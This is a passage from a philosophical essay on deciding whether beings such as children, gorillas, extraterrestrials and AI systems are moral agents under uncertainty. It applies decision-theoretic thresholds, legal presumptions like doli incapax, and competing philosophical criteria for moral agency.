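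He presents this as a starting point and acknowledges its limits. It requires a measure of welfare that can compare an octopus with a crab, and there is no agreed measure. It also requires us to know how a mental capacity affects an animal's welfare, which is obvious for pain but unclear for most other capacities. Even stress might sometimes benefit captive animals by helping them learn.

Moral agency raises two further difficulties. Many of the costs of a mistake about an animal's moral agency fall on humans, such as the victim of an attack or the animal's owner, so we have to count costs to humans too. And some of the costs are not losses of welfare, since blaming someone who could not have known better is unfair even if he never finds out.

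### Deriving a threshold

Despite those difficulties, the reasoning behind Birch's proposal works for any costs that we can compare. Let *p* be the probability that a being is a moral agent, *F* the cost of false attribution and *D* the cost of false denial. If we treat the being as a moral agent, we make a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If we do not, the expected cost is *pD*. Treating it as a moral agent has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pD*, or equivalently when

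*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*).

Suppose false attribution is nine times as bad as false denial, so that *F* is 9 and *D* is 1. The threshold is then 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Now suppose a being passes a test and our credence that it is a moral agent rises to 0.6. We should treat it as a moral agent if the mistakes are equally bad, but not if false attribution is nine times as bad. In that case, treating it as a moral agent has an expected loss of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, while not doing so has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

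Legal scholars, whose work Jellema (2025) reviews in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, have used the same formula since the 1960s to interpret proof beyond reasonable doubt. They often start from the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91 per cent.

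This calculation leaves out the value of correct decisions. Strictly, the harm of a mistake is how much worse its outcome is than that of the correct decision. Jellema takes an example from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, who gives a false conviction a value of −10, a false acquittal −1, a correct acquittal 0 and a correct conviction +1. A false conviction is then 10 points worse than acquitting the innocent person, and a false acquittal is 2 points worse than convicting the guilty one, so the threshold falls to 10/12, or about 83 per cent. With Blackstone's ratio held fixed, different proposals for the value of correct verdicts give thresholds from 55 to 95 per cent.

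People also disagree widely about how bad different mistakes are. Jellema describes a survey that asked whether it was worse to physically restrain a patient in a psychiatric hospital needlessly or to fail to restrain one who needed it. For the median former patient, one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain. For the median doctor, one failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. By the formula, the former patients should want to be more than 99 per cent sure before restraining anyone, while the doctors could act at 12.5 per cent. If people with experience of the same hospitals differ this much, we should not expect easy agreement about how bad it would be to misjudge the moral agency of gorillas or extraterrestrials.

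### What each mistake about moral agency costs

People who falsely attribute moral agency to a being may blame or punish it when it could not have understood what it was doing. If visitors to Cincinnati Zoo had thought the gorilla Harambe was wicked, some would have seen his shooting as deserved. That judgment would have been unjust to him, even though the staff would have shot him anyway.

Wrongly attributing moral agency to a being can also lead people to excuse the humans responsible for what it does. Suppose a man trains his dog to attack strangers and it bites a child. Neighbours who blame the dog may hold the man less accountable. The same worry applies to the makers of machines that cause harm. But one party's responsibility need not reduce another's. If a gang leader sends a sixteen-year-old to burgle a house, the leader is no less to blame because the sixteen-year-old is also to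 blame. A firm rule that owners answer for their dogs, whether or not anyone blames the dogs, would prevent much of this harm and so lower the threshold of evidence for attributing moral agency.

Wrongly denying that a being is a moral agent can leave nobody answerable for a wrong it commits. Suppose the panel mistakenly decides that TJ, Semler's extraterrestrial, is not a moral agent, and TJ then burns down a neighbour's house out of spite. The neighbour can ask the authorities to lock TJ up, as they might a dangerous animal, but she cannot demand an explanation or an apology, because officially TJ did nothing wrong.

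TJ would lose something as well. People who think that TJ cannot do wrong will deny TJ standing as a participant in moral life. They will manage TJ instead of arguing with TJ, they will not rely on TJ's promises, and when TJ accuses one of them of cheating, they may not hear it as an accusation. The stakes seem lower for Binti Jua. If she is a moral agent and nobody notices, she misses some credit, though a medal from the American Legion was unlikely to convey that credit to her.

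These costs depend on what people do next, so the burden of proof for a single being may differ from one decision to another. Imprisoning TJ as a punishment would be terrible if TJ were not responsible, so costs of 9 and 1 seem about right. Asking TJ to explain the fire does little harm if TJ is not a moral agent, and refusing to ask does about as much harm if TJ is one, so costs of 1 and 1 may be fairer. At a credence of 0.60, the panel should therefore ask for the explanation but not impose the punishment. The costs also depend on whether TJ is a moral patient. If TJ cannot suffer or have interests, undeserved punishment does not harm TJ, though it may still shield whoever sent TJ to Earth from scrutiny.

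### Why precaution does not settle the matter

Birch makes the precautionary argument that we should protect an animal while the evidence about its pain is in dispute. Where this argument works, it is because recognising a possible moral patient mostly means protecting it, and unnecessary protection rarely hurts the recipient.

Recognising a possible moral agent means holding it to obligations and blaming it when it falls short, so following the rule "when in doubt, recognise the agent" partly means blaming when in doubt. We protect five-year-olds however much they understand, and nobody thinks caution requires us to hold all of them responsible for theft just because some may understand it quite well.

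Precaution does not settle whether to attribute or deny moral agency when we are unsure, because either mistake can wrong the being that precaution is supposed to protect. For example, an adult whom a court wrongly declares incapable of running her own life can have a serious complaint even if she is perfectly safe.

If every moral agent is also a moral patient, evidence that TJ is an agent is a good reason to protect TJ, but not yet a reason to blame TJ for anything.

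### Danaher on unknown minds

Danaher (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds*, examines risk asymmetry arguments, such as Birch's argument about pain. They concern choices in which one option would be seriously wrong if an uncertain moral claim were true, but only slightly better than the alternative if it were false. The conclusion is that we should choose the alternative. Philosophers have made such arguments about animals and foetuses, and more recently about robots. Danaher writes about moral status and friendship, not moral agency, but the objections he discusses apply to any argument of this form.

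One objection is that the argument seems absurd if we have to take tiny probabilities seriously. Perhaps there is some minute chance that rocks are conscious and that we hurt them whenever we step on them. The philosopher Dan Moller replies that we should ignore infinitesimal risks, as we do elsewhere. Danaher finds this unsatisfying because people disagree about which risks are large enough to count, and some think the chance of a conscious robot is vanishingly small. He suggests that the argument may have no force for them. Alternatively, we could keep the tiny chance in the calculation and weigh it against the benefits of acting as usual. The benefits of walking about may outweigh a very small risk to rocks.

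The objection seems less troubling for moral agency than for suffering. A tiny probability matters only if the possible loss is enormous. The suffering of billions of insects could add up to such a loss, but failing to hold them responsible seems unlikely to.

Another objection is that these arguments assume consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. Danaher replies "not quite", because the costs may include violations of rights, which a consequentialist need not count as costs in themselves. But he accepts that minimising expected moral costs is a consequentialist way of handling uncertainty, and that people who reject it will not find the argument appealing. This matters for blame because many people think we may not punish someone who is probably innocent, however useful the punishment would be. They can still use the threshold formula, but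 only after ruling out such punishments.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson makes a more technical complaint, that people who reason in this way care about doing the right thing, whatever it happens to be, when they should care about the particular things that make acts right. A person who refrains from kicking a dog only because kicking might turn out to be wrong does seem to lack concern for the dog. Danaher does not try to answer Weatherson in full, but he finds it hard to see why moral uncertainty should differ so much from other kinds. This reply is stronger where the uncertainty is partly factual. If we don't know whether TJ understood that the neighbour was asleep in the house, hesitating to blame TJ shows concern for TJ rather than a fixation on being in the right.

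Danaher defends the method but uses it to reach a conclusion that few of its users share. Most of them assume that wrongly including a being in the moral community does very little harm. Danaher cites a study by Joshua Rottman and colleagues, who asked about 1,000 Americans to place people, animals and parts of nature in circles of moral concern. About a third of the participants placed animals and nature ahead of marginalised humans, and the total amount of concern appeared to be the same whoever received it. If moral concern is limited, giving it to robots that do not deserve it may take it from humans who do. We could also avoid much of the harm of wrongly excluding robots by not building ones with a doubtful claim to moral status. He therefore leans towards denying robots moral status, though he marginally favours accepting artificial beings as friends.

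He admits that this rests heavily on one study with an unrepresentative sample. The study also asked people to rank beings, which is weak evidence that they would withhold help from any of them. He argues more persuasively that we have to look for evidence of the harms and benefits of both mistakes, not just announce that one is worse. There seems to be hardly any such evidence for moral agency. For example, nobody appears to have measured whether people who blame a dog for biting blame its owner less.

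### Children, adults and the criminal law

Criminal courts have not applied a single burden of proof in deciding whom to hold responsible. The old English presumption that children aged ten to thirteen were incapable of crime, known as *doli incapax*, put the burden on the prosecution. In *C (A Minor) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1995), the defendant was a twelve-year-old who had held the handlebars of a motorcycle while another boy tried to remove its chain and padlock. A lower court had upheld his conviction and declared the presumption outdated. In that court's decision, *C (A Minor) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1994), Laws J complained that the presumption was "out of step with the general law", because prosecutors did not have to prove that an adult had understood his act to be seriously wrong.

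The House of Lords disagreed and restored the presumption. According to The Independent's law report on the case, *Children under 14 not capable of crime* (1995), the prosecution needed "clear evidence, apart from the evidence of the offence itself", that the child had known his act was seriously wrong. Parliament abolished the presumption three years later. Most commentators assumed this settled the matter, but *Hello, Doli?… or is it Goodbye?* (Wortley, 2007) describes a judgment suggesting that a child might still raise incapacity as a defence. The House of Lords rejected that idea in 2009, holding in another twelve-year-old's case that Parliament had abolished the defence as well (LCCSA, *R v JTB (on appeal from R v T)*, 2009).

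Australia kept the presumption. The defendant in *RP v The Queen* (2016) had been about eleven and a half at the time of two sexual offences against a younger child, and was of very low intelligence. The High Court of Australia quashed his convictions because the prosecution had not proved that he understood his actions were morally wrong. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Proving the criminal responsibility of children* takes from the case the rule that the act alone cannot prove such understanding, "however horrifying or obviously wrong the act may be".

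Australians still argue about the presumption. Critics have called it over-protective, because it can prevent prosecutions, and under-protective, because prosecutors can rebut it too easily. Legislatures have also changed the minimum age of criminal responsibility, below which no evidence can make a child criminally liable. The Northern Territory raised it from ten to twelve in 2023 and lowered it to ten again in 2024. Victoria legislated in 2024 to raise its own minimum age to twelve.

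A similar rule for gorillas would be hard to meet. However kind the rescue looked, Binti Jua's admirers would need separate evidence that she understood what was at stake for the boy. In a child's case, prosecutors might find such evidence in what the child told the police or what parents and teachers had taught him, but nobody can interview a gorilla about a rescue in the same way.

Adults face the opposite presumption. English law has presumed every adult defendant sane since M'Naghten's Case in 1843, so the defence must prove insanity to the civil standard. Roughly, an English court will hold an adult responsible if he was at least as likely sane as not, whereas an Australian court will hold a twelve-year-old responsible only if it is sure he understood that what he did was wrong.

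The presumption about children is easy to defend by weighing how bad each kind of error would be. Most twelve-year-olds probably know that stealing is seriously wrong, so a court that looked only at probabilities would presume that they understood. But if convicting a child who did not understand is nine times as bad as acquitting one who did, even an 80 per cent chance that he understood is not enough to justify a conviction. The High Court of Australia instead bases the presumption on a claim about what children are like, that those under fourteen are not developed enough to appreciate right and wrong. This claim becomes less plausible as children approach fourteen.

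The presumption of sanity is harder to explain by comparing the harm of each error. A threshold of 0.5 would mean that convicting an insane person was no worse than acquitting a sane one, and few people who accept Blackstone's ratio would agree. The presumption makes more sense on other grounds. Nearly all adults are sane, the defendant usually has the best access to evidence about his own mind, and many defendants would claim insanity if courts had to disprove every such claim. These grounds don't help much with TJ, because TJ has no obvious comparison group and, if scientists cannot explain TJ's inner workings, TJ may not be able to either.

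Unlike philosophy, the law also specifies what someone has to prove. The child must be shown to have known that his act was seriously wrong, and the adult to have had a disease of the mind that left him unable to know what he was doing or that it was wrong. Someone who demanded 90 per cent confidence before calling Binti Jua a moral agent would still have to say which abilities moral agency requires.

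## Competing criteria for moral agency

Suppose a four-year-old pushes her brother off a chair because she wants to sit there. She meant to do it, it hurt him, and she has heard many times that pushing is wrong. Whether she is a moral agent depends on the criterion, meaning the properties that are necessary or sufficient for moral agency. Some philosophers would ask where her intention came from. Others would ask whether she can think about what she ought to do, or whether she can feel ashamed afterwards.

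A criterion for moral agency can fail by including things nobody would seriously blame, such as email filters, or by excluding people we rightly hold responsible. Each leading criterion is open to at least one of these objections.

### Intentions that come from freedom

On what Behdadi and Munthe call the standard view, a moral agent must be rational, have free will or autonomy, and be phenomenally conscious, which means that there is something it is like to be that agent. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, gives a more exact version. She takes from contemporary action theory five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as action and so be open to moral evaluation:

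1. The agent has an internal state made up of mental states such as beliefs and desires, one of which is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, by moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect on the world.
5. The effect is on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

These conditions explain why we hold people responsible for a shove but not for a sneeze. Johnson treats the intending as the most important condition. She imagines that John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires about Mary and that each has a gun within reach, but only John shoots her. The difference is that John freely formed an intending to act. Behdadi and Munthe's summary of her conditions omits the intending, which makes the conditions look easier for a machine to satisfy than they are.

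Johnson thinks that computers can easily meet the last four conditions. For example, a signal from a computer can turn off a life-support machine. But she denies that computers have mental states, and says that even if they did, they would have no intendings that arise from freedom.

Apart from freedom, Johnson's conditions for moral agency are very easy to meet. A four-year-old meets them when she pushes her brother, and so does a dog that bites a postman to drive him away. If neither is a moral agent, it must be because their intentions lack the right kind of freedom, but Johnson says little about what kind that is. She admits that human behaviour is "somewhat mysterious" because it is non-deterministic.

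Without an account of freedom, we cannot check whether a new kind of being has it. Johnson accepts this for computers that behave non-deterministically, writing that we have no way of knowing whether their behaviour is like ours in the way that matters morally. Yet she concludes that computers can never be independent moral agents. This ignorance is a reason to suspend judgement, so her conclusion has to rest on something else, such as her further argument that computers are always products of human design.

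If freedom requires that earlier causes don't settle what people do, then determinism would mean that nobody, including adults, is a moral agent. Many philosophers reply that a person is free enough for moral agency if she can recognise reasons and act on them, whatever caused her to have that ability. By this standard adults are free, but so would be a machine that could recognise reasons and act on them.

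### Behaviour at a chosen level

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define moral agency without appeal to mental states. They count something as an agent if it is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus), and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Such an agent is a moral agent if it can act for good or evil. Behdadi and Munthe replace "autonomous" with "independent", because philosophers usually mean something much stronger by autonomy.

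Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. MENACE, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, built from matchboxes, illustrates this. Each of about 300 boxes stood for a board position and held coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator chose the machine's move by drawing a bead at random from the right box. After a loss, the operator removed a bead for each move the machine had made, and after a win added several more. The machine stopped losing after enough games.

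Someone who watches a single game sees the machine respond to its opponent and choose moves with no visible cause, but does not see it adapt. Its play improves over a whole tournament, so at that level it is an agent. But someone who looks inside the boxes finds a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at that level the machine does not adapt and is not an agent.

Nobody observes another person's mental states directly, so we decide that people are moral agents from what they do and how they respond. Floridi and Sanders therefore see no need for a concept of moral agency that requires anything more. This does not follow, because the evidence for something can be different from the thing itself, as a rash is evidence of measles but is not the disease. Johansson proposes treating beings that show the usual outward signs as if they had the mental capacities that the traditional concept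 requires. Behdadi and Munthe point out that this would let us keep both that concept and our ordinary ways of applying it.

An email filter that learns which messages its owner throws away could one day delete a job offer. It interacts, changes without prompting and adapts, and the deletion harms its owner. By this criterion the filter is a moral agent, though nobody would hold it responsible. Floridi and Sanders can accept that result because they separate morality from responsibility, so a moral agent need not be responsible for anything. But if a moral agent is a being that we can in principle hold responsible, meeting their conditions is not enough to be one.

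The role of the observer causes a further difficulty. Saying that MENACE adapts at one level and not at another is harmless, but it is more troubling to say that TJ, Semler's extraterrestrial, stops being a moral agent once scientists work out the rules by which TJ's brain changes. A complete neuroscience would threaten the moral agency of humans in the same way. Floridi and Sanders could answer that some levels suit a purpose better than others, and that the level for judging conduct should leave out brain mechanisms. That is plausible, but then we need a reason for choosing that level, and the reason will probably involve something like responding to reasons, which is not among their three conditions.

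### Acting on the thought that one ought to

In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) holds that morality requires "normative self-government", the ability to act because one thinks one ought to. She thinks that scientists who find the rudiments of morality in the altruism of apes have paid too little attention to this ability. A gorilla who comforts a crying infant may be moved by the infant's distress, but for Korsgaard that would not be enough. Her criterion concerns the form of a motive as well as its content. Two people might both want to help a lost child, one because he can't bear the crying and the other because she thinks she ought to. Only the second is governing herself by a norm, and Korsgaard believes that non-rational animals cannot do this.

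The criterion fits well with how blame works. A person who is aware of what is prompting her to act can ask whether she should act on it. When we blame her, we assume she could have asked this and followed the answer. If she could not, we might still frighten or train her out of the behaviour, but telling her she ought to have known better would be pointless.

Huckleberry Finn's case shows that a good act need not come from the thought that one ought to do it. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but finds that he can't. Most readers think that he did right and give him credit for it. As Semler points out in discussing consciousness, what someone needs in order to be a moral agent may differ from what they need on a particular occasion. Huck plainly has the capacity that Korsgaard describes, even if it misleads him here, so his case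 is not a counterexample to her view.

A harder case would be a woman whose brain injury has left her compassion intact but taken away her ability to think about what she ought to do. She sits up with a sick neighbour because he is frightened. It seems wrong to say that her kindness has no more moral significance than a warm blanket, but also wrong to blame her if she falls asleep.

### Rowlands on scrutiny and control

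Mark Rowlands thinks we can describe such a person without calling her a moral agent. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), he argues that philosophers who demand reflection rely on a chain of claims, which we can reconstruct as follows:

1. A being has control over its motives only if it can scrutinise them, and scrutiny is what gives it that control.
2. Its motives have normative force only if it has control over them, because it makes no sense to say that it ought to resist a motive that it cannot resist.
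3. Only motives with normative force can be moral reasons.

If all three are true, a being that cannot scrutinise its motives cannot act for moral reasons, and that rules out most or all other animals.

Rowlands disputes the claim that controlling a motive requires scrutinising it. Suppose a man wants to hit someone, notices the wish, judges it shameful and walks away. According to the claim, he could not have controlled the wish without scrutinising it. But his judgement also moves him to act, so the claim must also explain how he controls the judgement. If he does so by scrutinising it, the same problem arises for the further scrutiny, and so on without end. If he can control the judgement without scrutiny, then control does not require scrutiny, and perhaps a gorilla can control her motives without it too.

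This regress is a good objection to the idea that scrutiny creates control where there was none, but it doesn't show that scrutiny adds nothing. An editor catches mistakes even though nobody checks the editor, and people who can examine their anger usually manage it better than people who can't. A follower of Korsgaard could also say that scrutiny matters because it allows us to act on a reason while recognising it as a reason, whether or not it gives us more control. The regress is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that animals never act for moral reasons than to the claim that we should not hold them responsible.

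Rowlands accepts something like this division. A gorilla who helps an infant out of concern for it would be a moral subject, acting for a moral reason without being responsible, and so would the woman with the brain injury. On his view, animals are not moral agents because they do not understand enough to be responsible. The category of moral subjects is hard to limit, though. A baby who cries because another baby is crying is affected by something that matters morally, but few people would say that the baby acts for a moral reason.

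In *The Moral Agency of Animals*, Ring argues that Rowlands's moral subjects only respond to moral reasons and do not act for them. Acting for a moral reason, she says, always involves a norm and requires the ability to track the reason. She also thinks Rowlands confuses moral agency with moral autonomy, an ideal some humans can aim for, and so wrongly denies that animals can be responsible. In her view, an animal can be responsible if it acts intentionally within its group's normative practices, such as those about harming others or sharing resources. Her position is close to the practice-focused view, on which moral agents are participants in practices of holding one another responsible.

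If Ring is right, few beings can be moral subjects without also being moral agents. On this view, a gorilla who merely responds to an infant's distress does not yet act for a moral reason, and a gorilla who does act for a moral reason, within a practice that has norms, may already be responsible. But the four-year-old on the chair makes it hard to give up the category of moral subjects who are not agents. We tell her that what she did was wrong, and mean it, while doubting that she is answerable for it as an adult would be.

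Semler allows for such cases by separating "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be wrong, from "responsible" moral agents, who can also be held responsible for their actions. Her distinction concerns which judgements we can properly make about a being, whereas Rowlands's concerns the being's reasons for acting. Still, if a being can do wrong without being responsible for it, Ring needs a separate argument that animals with norms are responsible for breaking them.

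### Whether a moral agent must be conscious

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma reports a general view that moral agency requires two capacities, which are together sufficient for it. The first is the capacity to choose one's acts freely. A person lacks it if, for example, someone else has injected him with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. The second is knowledge of right and wrong. This requires an adequate understanding of concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and a grasp of basic principles, such as the one against harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. It also requires the ability to see which facts make a principle relevant and to apply it correctly in clear cases.

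Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that both capacities require consciousness, though neither is defined in terms of it. He adds that it is rational to praise or censure only beings that can experience states like pride and shame. Behdadi and Munthe read a 2009 article of his differently, as making consciousness a condition of responsibility but perhaps not of moral agency. That position is inconsistent with the claim in Himma's abstract that being a moral agent involves being accountable.

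Semler argues that a being could have the core capacities for moral agency without phenomenal consciousness. The capacities she considers are action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. She accepts that a moral agent needs "access consciousness", meaning that information in one part of its mind is available for memory and reasoning. A being with only access consciousness might scream and pull its hand off a hot stove without feeling pain.

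On action, Semler argues that beliefs, desires and intentions need not feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and uses that belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, without the belief feeling like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any special feeling. On concepts, Semler relies on the idea that having a concept means being able to use it accurately and appropriately. She allows that this may be demanding. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute, and someone with moral concepts should probably be able to tell a moral rule from a convention.

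But Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious, so their cases show only that a particular belief or desire need not come with a feeling. They do not show that a being that had never felt anything could have beliefs and desires. To support that further claim, Semler appeals to the most popular theories of belief, which define it by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal role. None of them seems to require feeling. Someone who thinks that a state is a belief only if its owner could become conscious of it will reject those theories or at least call them incomplete. Semler cites Carissa Véliz as arguing that algorithms are "moral zombies" that cannot respond to reasons because they are not sentient.

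Theories of belief also do not answer Himma's point about pride and shame. Suppose TJ is not conscious and has burned down a neighbour's house. When she complains, TJ admits it was wrong, rebuilds the house and never does anything like it again. Blaming TJ seems to have worked, and for the right reasons, although TJ felt nothing. This will not satisfy the neighbour if she wanted TJ to feel remorse, but we do not usually say that a person who makes full amends without much feeling was never responsible. Semler concedes part of Himma's point, since she thinks a lack of consciousness would bar an artificial moral agent from some roles in the moral community, though not from being a moral agent.

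Theorists of group agency often say that companies can be moral agents even though they are not conscious. Semler recognises that this does not settle whether moral agency requires consciousness, because a company has conscious members and its moral agency may depend on theirs.

Dropping the consciousness requirement does not make today's machines moral agents. In her thesis, completed in January 2025, Semler argued that existing AI systems lacked the mental states needed for intentional action and had only minimal moral competence. These claims concern what particular systems can do, so they need rechecking as the systems change.

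### Degrees of moral agency

The philosopher Tom Regan held that beings who cannot apply moral principles to their choices can do neither right nor wrong. A child would therefore become a moral agent only on passing some threshold while growing up. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, rejects such thresholds and argues that moral agency comes in degrees and consists of several capacities, some for knowing what is right and others for controlling oneself. Capacities of either kind may be more emotional or more intellectual. Guilt, for example, may help a person both to see that an act is wrong and to refrain from it.

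Simoneau-Gilbert's account of animals begins with emotional contagion, in which one animal catches another's feelings. She argues that this gives animals and young children access to the badness of others' suffering. An animal that can also recognise when someone acts on purpose has access to what makes it wrong to cause suffering intentionally. If it also forms relationships, it can come to expect better treatment from others, and its anger expresses that expectation. She concludes that we may be justified in holding some domesticated animals responsible for what they do.

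This fits the way children gradually become moral agents. A child may understand that hitting is wrong years before she can reliably stop herself. It also explains why people find the woman with the brain injury hard to classify, since she has some of the relevant capacities and lacks others.

Hens are a more awkward case. Simoneau-Gilbert cites research in which scientists observed emotional contagion in some birds, including hens responding to their chicks. If contagion contributes to moral agency, a hen seems to have a little of it. Perhaps that is acceptable if the amount is very small. The more serious worry is that the hen may only feel bad herself, without any access to the badness of the chick's suffering. If moving the chick out of earshot would content her as much as ending its suffering, she learns nothing from her distress about what is bad for the chick.

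Degrees and thresholds are also compatible. People vary in how well they drive, but each either has a licence or does not. Similarly, we might agree that moral understanding comes in degrees and still require a minimum before we blame anyone. But it would be hard to argue that understanding below that minimum is irrelevant to moral agency.

If moral agency comes in degrees, being 50 per cent sure that a chimpanzee is a full moral agent is different from being sure that it is half of one. In the first case, further evidence might show that full blame is appropriate or that no blame is. In the second, partial blame may already be right, and there may be nothing left to find out. The formula that compares the harms of false attribution and false denial assumes that a being either is a moral agent or isn't. To use it for a graded property, we would have to ask whether the being has enough moral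 agency for a particular response, such as a reprimand or a prison sentence.

### Applying the criteria

The four-year-old is harder to classify than a toddler, who on Semler's view has no moral concepts. The psychologist Judith Smetana found in 1981 that preschool children tended to think hitting was wrong even if no rule forbade it, but did not think this about breaches of convention. This is some evidence that the four-year-old knows what "wrong" means, though it doesn't show that she can govern herself by it.

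A language-model agent is a program that uses a system trained on text to plan and carry out tasks. Whether it meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions depends partly on the level of abstraction at which it is described. Its trained parameters usually stay fixed while it works, but the notes it keeps can change its behaviour. Behdadi and Munthe report that some writers use the independence condition to exclude machines, on the grounds that designers constrain how machines develop.

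In the table, "disputed" marks a verdict that people can reasonably contest even if they accept the criterion. The verdict on an adult is disputed under Johnson's conditions because some philosophers agree with Johnson that responsibility requires a certain kind of freedom but deny that anyone has it. Most verdicts apply a philosopher's criterion to a case the philosopher did not discuss.

| Criterion | Typical adult | Four-year-old | Chimpanzee | Language-model agent |
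|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intendings that arise from freedom (Johnson) | Yes (disputed) | Yes (disputed) | No (disputed) | No (disputed) |
| Interactivity, independence and adaptability (Floridi and Sanders) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (disputed) |
| Acting on the thought that one ought to (Korsgaard) | Yes | Yes (disputed) | No (disputed) | No (disputed) |
| Enough understanding to be responsible (Rowlands) | Yes | No (disputed) | No, but perhaps a moral subject | No (disputed) |
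| Intentional action within normative practices (Ring) | Yes | Yes (disputed) | Yes (disputed) | No (disputed) |
| Free choice and moral knowledge, both presupposing consciousness (Himma) | Yes | Yes (disputed) | No | No (disputed) |
| Action, moral concepts, responsiveness and understanding, without consciousness (Semler) | Yes | No (disputed) | No (disputed) | No (disputed) |
| Several capacities that come in degrees (Simoneau-Gilbert) | To a high degree | To some degree | To some degree (disputed) | Little or none (disputed) |

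## How disagreement over criteria lets evidence be set aside

A chimpanzee easily meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency and probably fails Korsgaard's. As long as philosophers disagree about which conditions are the right ones, a sceptic can accept almost anything that researchers discover about chimpanzees and still deny that they are moral agents. The reasoning runs as follows:

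1. Researchers find good evidence that a being has some property, such as concern for others.
2. The sceptic replies that this property is not enough for moral agency.
3. No agreed criterion settles whether it is enough.
4. The burden of proof lies with whoever claims that the being is a moral agent.
5. So the claim fails, and we should go on denying that the being is a moral agent.

If researchers then find evidence that chimpanzees follow rules or feel guilt, the same steps lead to the same conclusion. The presumption began as rebuttable, but it now works like the English rule that children under ten cannot be guilty of a crime, which no evidence about a particular child can overturn.

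Much of the trouble comes from step 4, which treats two burdens of proof as one. Someone who says that chimpanzees care about each other should have to show that they do. But whether caring is enough for moral agency is a separate question about moral agency itself. A sceptic who says that it isn't enough has also taken a position on that question, and it is not obvious why only her opponent should have to defend one. Step 5 is also too strong, because failure to prove a claim leaves us free to suspend judgement.

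Researchers often agree about what an animal did and still disagree about whether it counts as moral. Fitzpatrick, in *Animal Morality*, reports relatively little disagreement about what animals do, or even about which psychological capacities their behaviour reveals. Most of the dispute is about the standard animals have to meet. He mentions exceptions, such as disagreement over how sophisticated animal empathy is, and the more recent Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives disputes over the evidence more weight.

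Something similar happens with machines. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) rejects the possibility that AI systems are moral agents because the attribute its definition requires is "not guaranteed or even plausible in digital systems". If the attribute is implausible in computers, that is a reason to deny that they are moral agents, but the claim of implausibility needs support. The lack of a guarantee doesn't distinguish computers from gorillas, extraterrestrials or, strictly speaking, other people.

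### Five replies to a finding

In experiments in the 1960s, rhesus monkeys went without food when they discovered that the lever that delivered it also gave another monkey an electric shock. A sceptic who doesn't want to call the monkeys moral agents can set this finding aside in several ways.

| Reply | What the sceptic might say |
|---|---|
| A simpler explanation | The monkeys found the other monkey's distress unpleasant and wanted it to stop. |
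| Irrelevance | They cared about the other monkey, but morality is not about caring. |
| Only a precursor | Morality evolved from concern like theirs, but theirs is not yet moral. |
| A further requirement | Moral agents need such concern, but they must also be able to ask whether they ought to act on it. |
| The wrong origin | Their restraint does not count, because instinct gave it to them. |

Only the simpler explanation casts doubt on the finding, and researchers could test it by giving each monkey a way to block out the sight and sound of the other. A monkey that used it and then took the food probably wanted relief for itself, but that motive would not so easily explain one that still went hungry. The other replies are objections to the criterion, so further experiments on caring could not answer them, even by proving that the monkeys cared.

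Sceptics often offer a simpler explanation first and raise another objection if it fails, which is reasonable. But if a sceptic would deny that the monkeys are moral agents whatever the experiment showed, the simpler explanation was not her reason for denying it, and saying so would save time.

Korsgaard replies that the essence of morality lies in normative self-government, "not in altruism or the pursuit of the greater good". On her view, an experiment on whether monkeys are kind is therefore irrelevant to whether they are moral, however well the researchers run it.

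Frans de Waal argued that other primates have empathy and a basic sense of fairness, but he was reluctant to call a chimpanzee a "moral being" because "sentiments do not suffice". He saw little evidence that other animals judge actions that don't affect them. How much the evidence of empathy and fairness counts toward moral agency depends on whether these capacities are part of morality or only came before it. Korsgaard could agree that our ancestors felt sympathy before they had morality without agreeing that sympathy is part of morality. De Waal thought sympathy was one of the building blocks of morality, so on his view an animal that has it has part of what a moral agent needs.

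Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce argue in their book *Wild Justice* that many social animals are moral, but they accept that only humans can put moral rules into words and teach them. They compare these abilities to the outer layers of a Russian doll whose inner layers we share with other animals. They and de Waal could agree about almost everything a chimpanzee can do and still disagree about whether to call it moral.

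The biologist Francisco Ayala adds three requirements: a moral agent must be able to anticipate how its actions will affect others, to see some things or deeds as more desirable than others, and to choose reflectively between courses of action. Since he considers each ability necessary, evidence that animals have one or two of them doesn't refute his denial that they are moral agents. Fitzpatrick notes strong evidence that many animals can predict the likely results of what they do, but he thinks Ayala means something richer, closer to imagining oneself in the future or in someone else's situation. Ayala's original statement already mentioned forming mental images of things that don't yet exist, so perhaps his readers just took the requirement too loosely, though it can look as if it was made stricter after animals had met it.

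The wrong-origin reply is most common in debates about machines. Johnson writes that however independently future computers behave, they will be "products (direct or indirect) of human behavior". Behdadi and Munthe interpret her as meaning that this origin would count against a machine even if it had every feature that would otherwise make it a moral agent.

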